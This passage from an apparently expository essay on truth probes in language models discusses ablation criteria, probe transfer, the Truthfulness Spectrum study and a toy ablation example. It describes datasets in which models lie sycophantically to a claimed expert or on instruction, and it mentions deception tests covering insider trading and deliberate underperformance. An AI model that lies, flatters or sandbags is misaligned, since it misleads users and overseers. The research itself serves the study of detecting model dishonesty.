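The first condition handles redundancy well. In Jiang's two-copy example, removing one coordinate fails the condition because the other copy remains, so unchanged answers are no evidence that the model doesn't use truth. The second condition guards against the opposite error of concluding that the model uses truth when its answers got worse because the ablation also removed something else. If no ablation can reduce information about truth without affecting plausibility, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate whether the activations represent truth or plausibility.

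Nobody can check every probe and every other property, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that experiments approximate. The test also covers only the activations the researcher has chosen. She notes that backup mechanisms in later layers could hide the effect of an ablation, and a copy of the truth value at another token position could do the same.

The misrepresentation criterion is the most disputed of the six. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong value to a statement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a related puzzle. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representation always required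 such information, misrepresentation would be impossible. Probing relies on a looser notion of information, in which a correlation counts even if it sometimes fails.

Testing truth probes for misrepresentation is useful because a model's own concept of truth differs from the researcher's labels when the model is mistaken. If a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its own truth direction should mark that statement as true, even though an accuracy score would count this as an error. If moving the statement's coordinate along this direction towards "false" made the model stop giving this answer, that would be better evidence for a concept of truth than another correct classification.

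Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't yet read. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. They also expect the test for uniformity to change as methods improve, so failing it may reflect the limits of current tools rather than of the model.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises another worry, that even a genuine representation may not be a belief. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false one is defective, but a model's representations may not be subject to any such standard. Some sceptics go further and argue that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal, since tracking truth may be a good way to predict text.

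### Transfer between datasets and model sizes

Most of the evidence on uniformity comes from training probes on one dataset and testing them on another. Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes transferred better in the larger ones. They suggest that small models represent surface features, while larger ones represent increasingly abstract properties. A model between these extremes might represent something like "close association", which would separate true from false statements about cities but fail on datasets where association isn't enough to tell them apart.

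Size may also matter because larger models have generally learned more facts. If a model encodes no information about whether a statement is true, no direction can classify it correctly. Poor transfer in a small model could therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than the lack of a general concept of truth. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing models only on facts that all of them have learned.

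A broader experiment on Llama-2-13B-chat trained about 1,500 probes across combinations of 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers. It compared each probe's accuracy on other datasets with that of probes trained directly on them. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the directly trained probes' accuracy. The best one recovered 92.8% on average, even though it was trained on statements about the categories of encyclopedia entries. Some directions in a mid-size model therefore transfer widely, but most ordinary training choices don't produce one.

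Vicidomini compared his axis with a logistic probe in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On CounterFact alone, the axis had an AUC of 0.792 and the probe 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis fell to 0.638, but the probe still scored 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction varies with the material and that a full probe does better because it can combine directions. But a logistic probe also scores statements along a single direction. Its AUC of 0.841 shows that one direction can separate true from false statements in the mixture fairly well, even though the direction of largest difference does not.

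### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the same model can contain truth directions of varying generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models in most ablation studies, but they repeated key parts on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

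They tested five domains: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and the ethical ones judge whether an action is wrong. They also built two datasets about lying:

- **Sycophantic lying:** The model answers an exam question, then answers it again after a self-described expert has suggested an answer. It counts as lying if it gives up its original answer for the expert's. In the comparison cases, the expert suggests the model's original answer and the model repeats it.
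- **Expectation-inverted lying:** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. False statements are then what the user expects, so the true ones count as lies.

The sycophancy dataset controls well for agreement with the prompt, because the model agrees with the user in both kinds of case. Ying and colleagues also used three existing deception tests, which cover insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance.

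Logistic probes reached an AUC above 0.95 within each domain and transferred well among the five kinds of truth. But probes trained on other material scored only about 0.55 on both new lying datasets, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

The labels in the expectation-inverted lying dataset are reversed, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the instruction would have an AUC of 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction must have changed the activations in a way that disrupts the probe. The probe trained on all the datasets can't be tracking literal truth either. It has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them after the instruction to be dishonest,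 so it tracks something closer to honesty as the user understands it.

The failure on sycophantic lying could be partly due to format, because choosing a lettered exam answer differs a lot from stating a simple fact. Running the probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions, without a user's opinion, would test this. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probes did better on the same task in base models, which have not had chat training. Probes trained on the four non-ethical domains reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, so chat training made more difference than size. In the Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

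### Why the geometry predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from a measure of its similarity to the probe trained on the target dataset. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, the measure is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

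Ying and colleagues leave the explanation for future work, but a possible one follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the scores. The probe trained on the target dataset separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so that probe's scores closely follow the truth labels. If the other probe's scores correlate highly with them, they also correlate highly with the labels, which gives a high AUC.

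The nearly linear relationship is also unsurprising. With normally distributed scores and equal numbers of true and false statements, correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with the labels correspond to AUCs of about 0.67, 0.79 and 0.92. The $R^2$ of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents truth. The result is mainly useful as a warning about the ordinary cosine, which was near zero for most pairs of domains, even though a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Nearly perpendicular probes can give almost the same scores, so the angle between them doesn't show that the model has separate truth concepts.

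### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection into a method they call Stratified INLP, to find both general and domain-specific directions. They ran the projections first on all domains together, then on smaller groups of domains, and finally on each domain separately, each time on what the previous stage had left. The last stage finds directions that work in only one domain.

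The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical truth, 100% accurate on insider trading, and in between on the other domains. The last directions found were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere. As with the 20 perpendicular truth probes in the earlier contrast-consistent search experiment, the number of directions doesn't measure how many truth signals the model has.

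The domain-specific directions may also track something other than truth. A language model wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". The original true statements were mostly affirmative, so negated statements in these datasets are more likely to be false. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements may contain such spurious features.

A second experiment used LEACE to erase truth information for one domain, then refitted the probes. The erased domain fell to chance, while probes trained on the others still worked almost perfectly within their own domains. Transfer between the remaining domains survived in some cases and failed in others, which suggests that groups of domains share different directions. For two domains with mean differences $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, erasing the first changes the second to

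$$\delta_2' = \delta_2 - \frac{w_1\cdot\delta_2}{w_1\cdot\delta_1}\,\delta_1,$$

where $w_1$ is the best probe for the first domain. This is zero only if the two mean differences are exactly parallel. Even a slight angle between them can leave enough for a refitted probe if the remainder lies where there is little noise. The domains could therefore share most of their truth signal and still pass this test of separateness.

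The existence of a general probe is equally weak evidence for a single concept. Suppose the model writes $y\,(1,0)$ for statements about cities and $y\,(0,1)$ for statements about arithmetic. A probe along $(1,1)$ classifies both perfectly, even though the two signals are orthogonal. Training a probe on every domain will find such a summed direction whenever one exists. A fairer test is to evaluate the probe on a domain absent from its training data, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on unseen tasks was about 70%.

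Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along these directions on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much each direction changed the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which lowers the ratio by about 7%. The effects grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 where the model was already most confident in the right answer, and were minimal where it initially favoured the wrong one.

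They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output. The test doesn't isolate the effect of generality, though. It used factual questions, which match the training data for most of the domain-specific directions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. A direction fitted to several factual domains but not to sycophancy would make a fairer comparison, as would random directions of the same length.

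These results weaken the assumption that a model has a single truth direction that ablation can remove. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the general direction does better on uniformity, but there is stronger evidence that the model uses the domain-specific directions. No direction in the experiments clearly satisfies both criteria. A model could still have a single concept of truth that later layers compute from several directions, or one that a linear probe doesn't capture. Deleting one fitted direction and finding no effect in another domain therefore wouldn't show that the model lacks a concept of truth.

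### Three imagined models

A toy example shows how far ablation can separate the possibilities. Let $y$ be a statement's truth value and $q$ its plausibility, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Three models store and use them differently:

- The **plausibility model** has activations $(q, 0)$ and answers "true" if the first coordinate is positive.
- The **redundant model** has activations $(y, y)$ and answers "true" if their sum is positive.
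- The **idle model** has activations $(y, q)$ and answers "true" if the second coordinate is positive, so it computes truth but never uses it.

Ordinary statements are plausible exactly when they are true. Among mixed statements, half of the true ones and half of the false ones are plausible. A model guesses at random if it has lost the coordinate it needs. In the table, the truth probe initially reads the first coordinate, and "accuracy" refers to the model's own answers.

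| Test | Plausibility model | Redundant model | Idle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary statements** | | | |
| AUC of the truth probe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refitted AUC without the first coordinate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy without the first coordinate | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy without the second coordinate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy after removing the mean difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
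| **Mixed statements** | | | |
| AUC of the truth probe | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy before any ablation | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Effect of removing the mean difference | None | Accuracy falls to 50% | None |

Removing the probe's direction from ordinary statements can't distinguish the redundant model from the idle one. In both, a refitted probe still works and the answers don't change. This is because the redundant model still has a copy of the truth value, while the idle model has lost the truth value and keeps only plausibility. Harding's first condition prevents a mistaken conclusion about use, because in both models a probe on the second coordinate gives predictions with the same certainty as before.

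Removing the mean difference is a worse test, because all three models then fail. In the idle model, the mean difference on ordinary statements is $(2, 2)$, so removing it deletes plausibility along with truth. A researcher who concluded from these failures that the answers depend on truth would be right about only one of the three models.

Only the redundant model answers mixed statements correctly, so they distinguish it from the others before any ablation. The plausibility model and the idle model always give the same answers, so only a probe can tell them apart. The idle model meets Harding's information criterion for representing truth but fails the use criterion, while the plausibility model doesn't represent truth at all.

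A harder case is a model that answers mixed statements correctly by using a copy of the truth value that the researcher hasn't found, and doesn't use the copy the probe reads. Like the redundant model, it still answers correctly after the researcher deletes the probed copy. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to find the other copy and delete it while leaving the probed copy intact. If the model still answers correctly, it can use the probed copy, at least as a backup.
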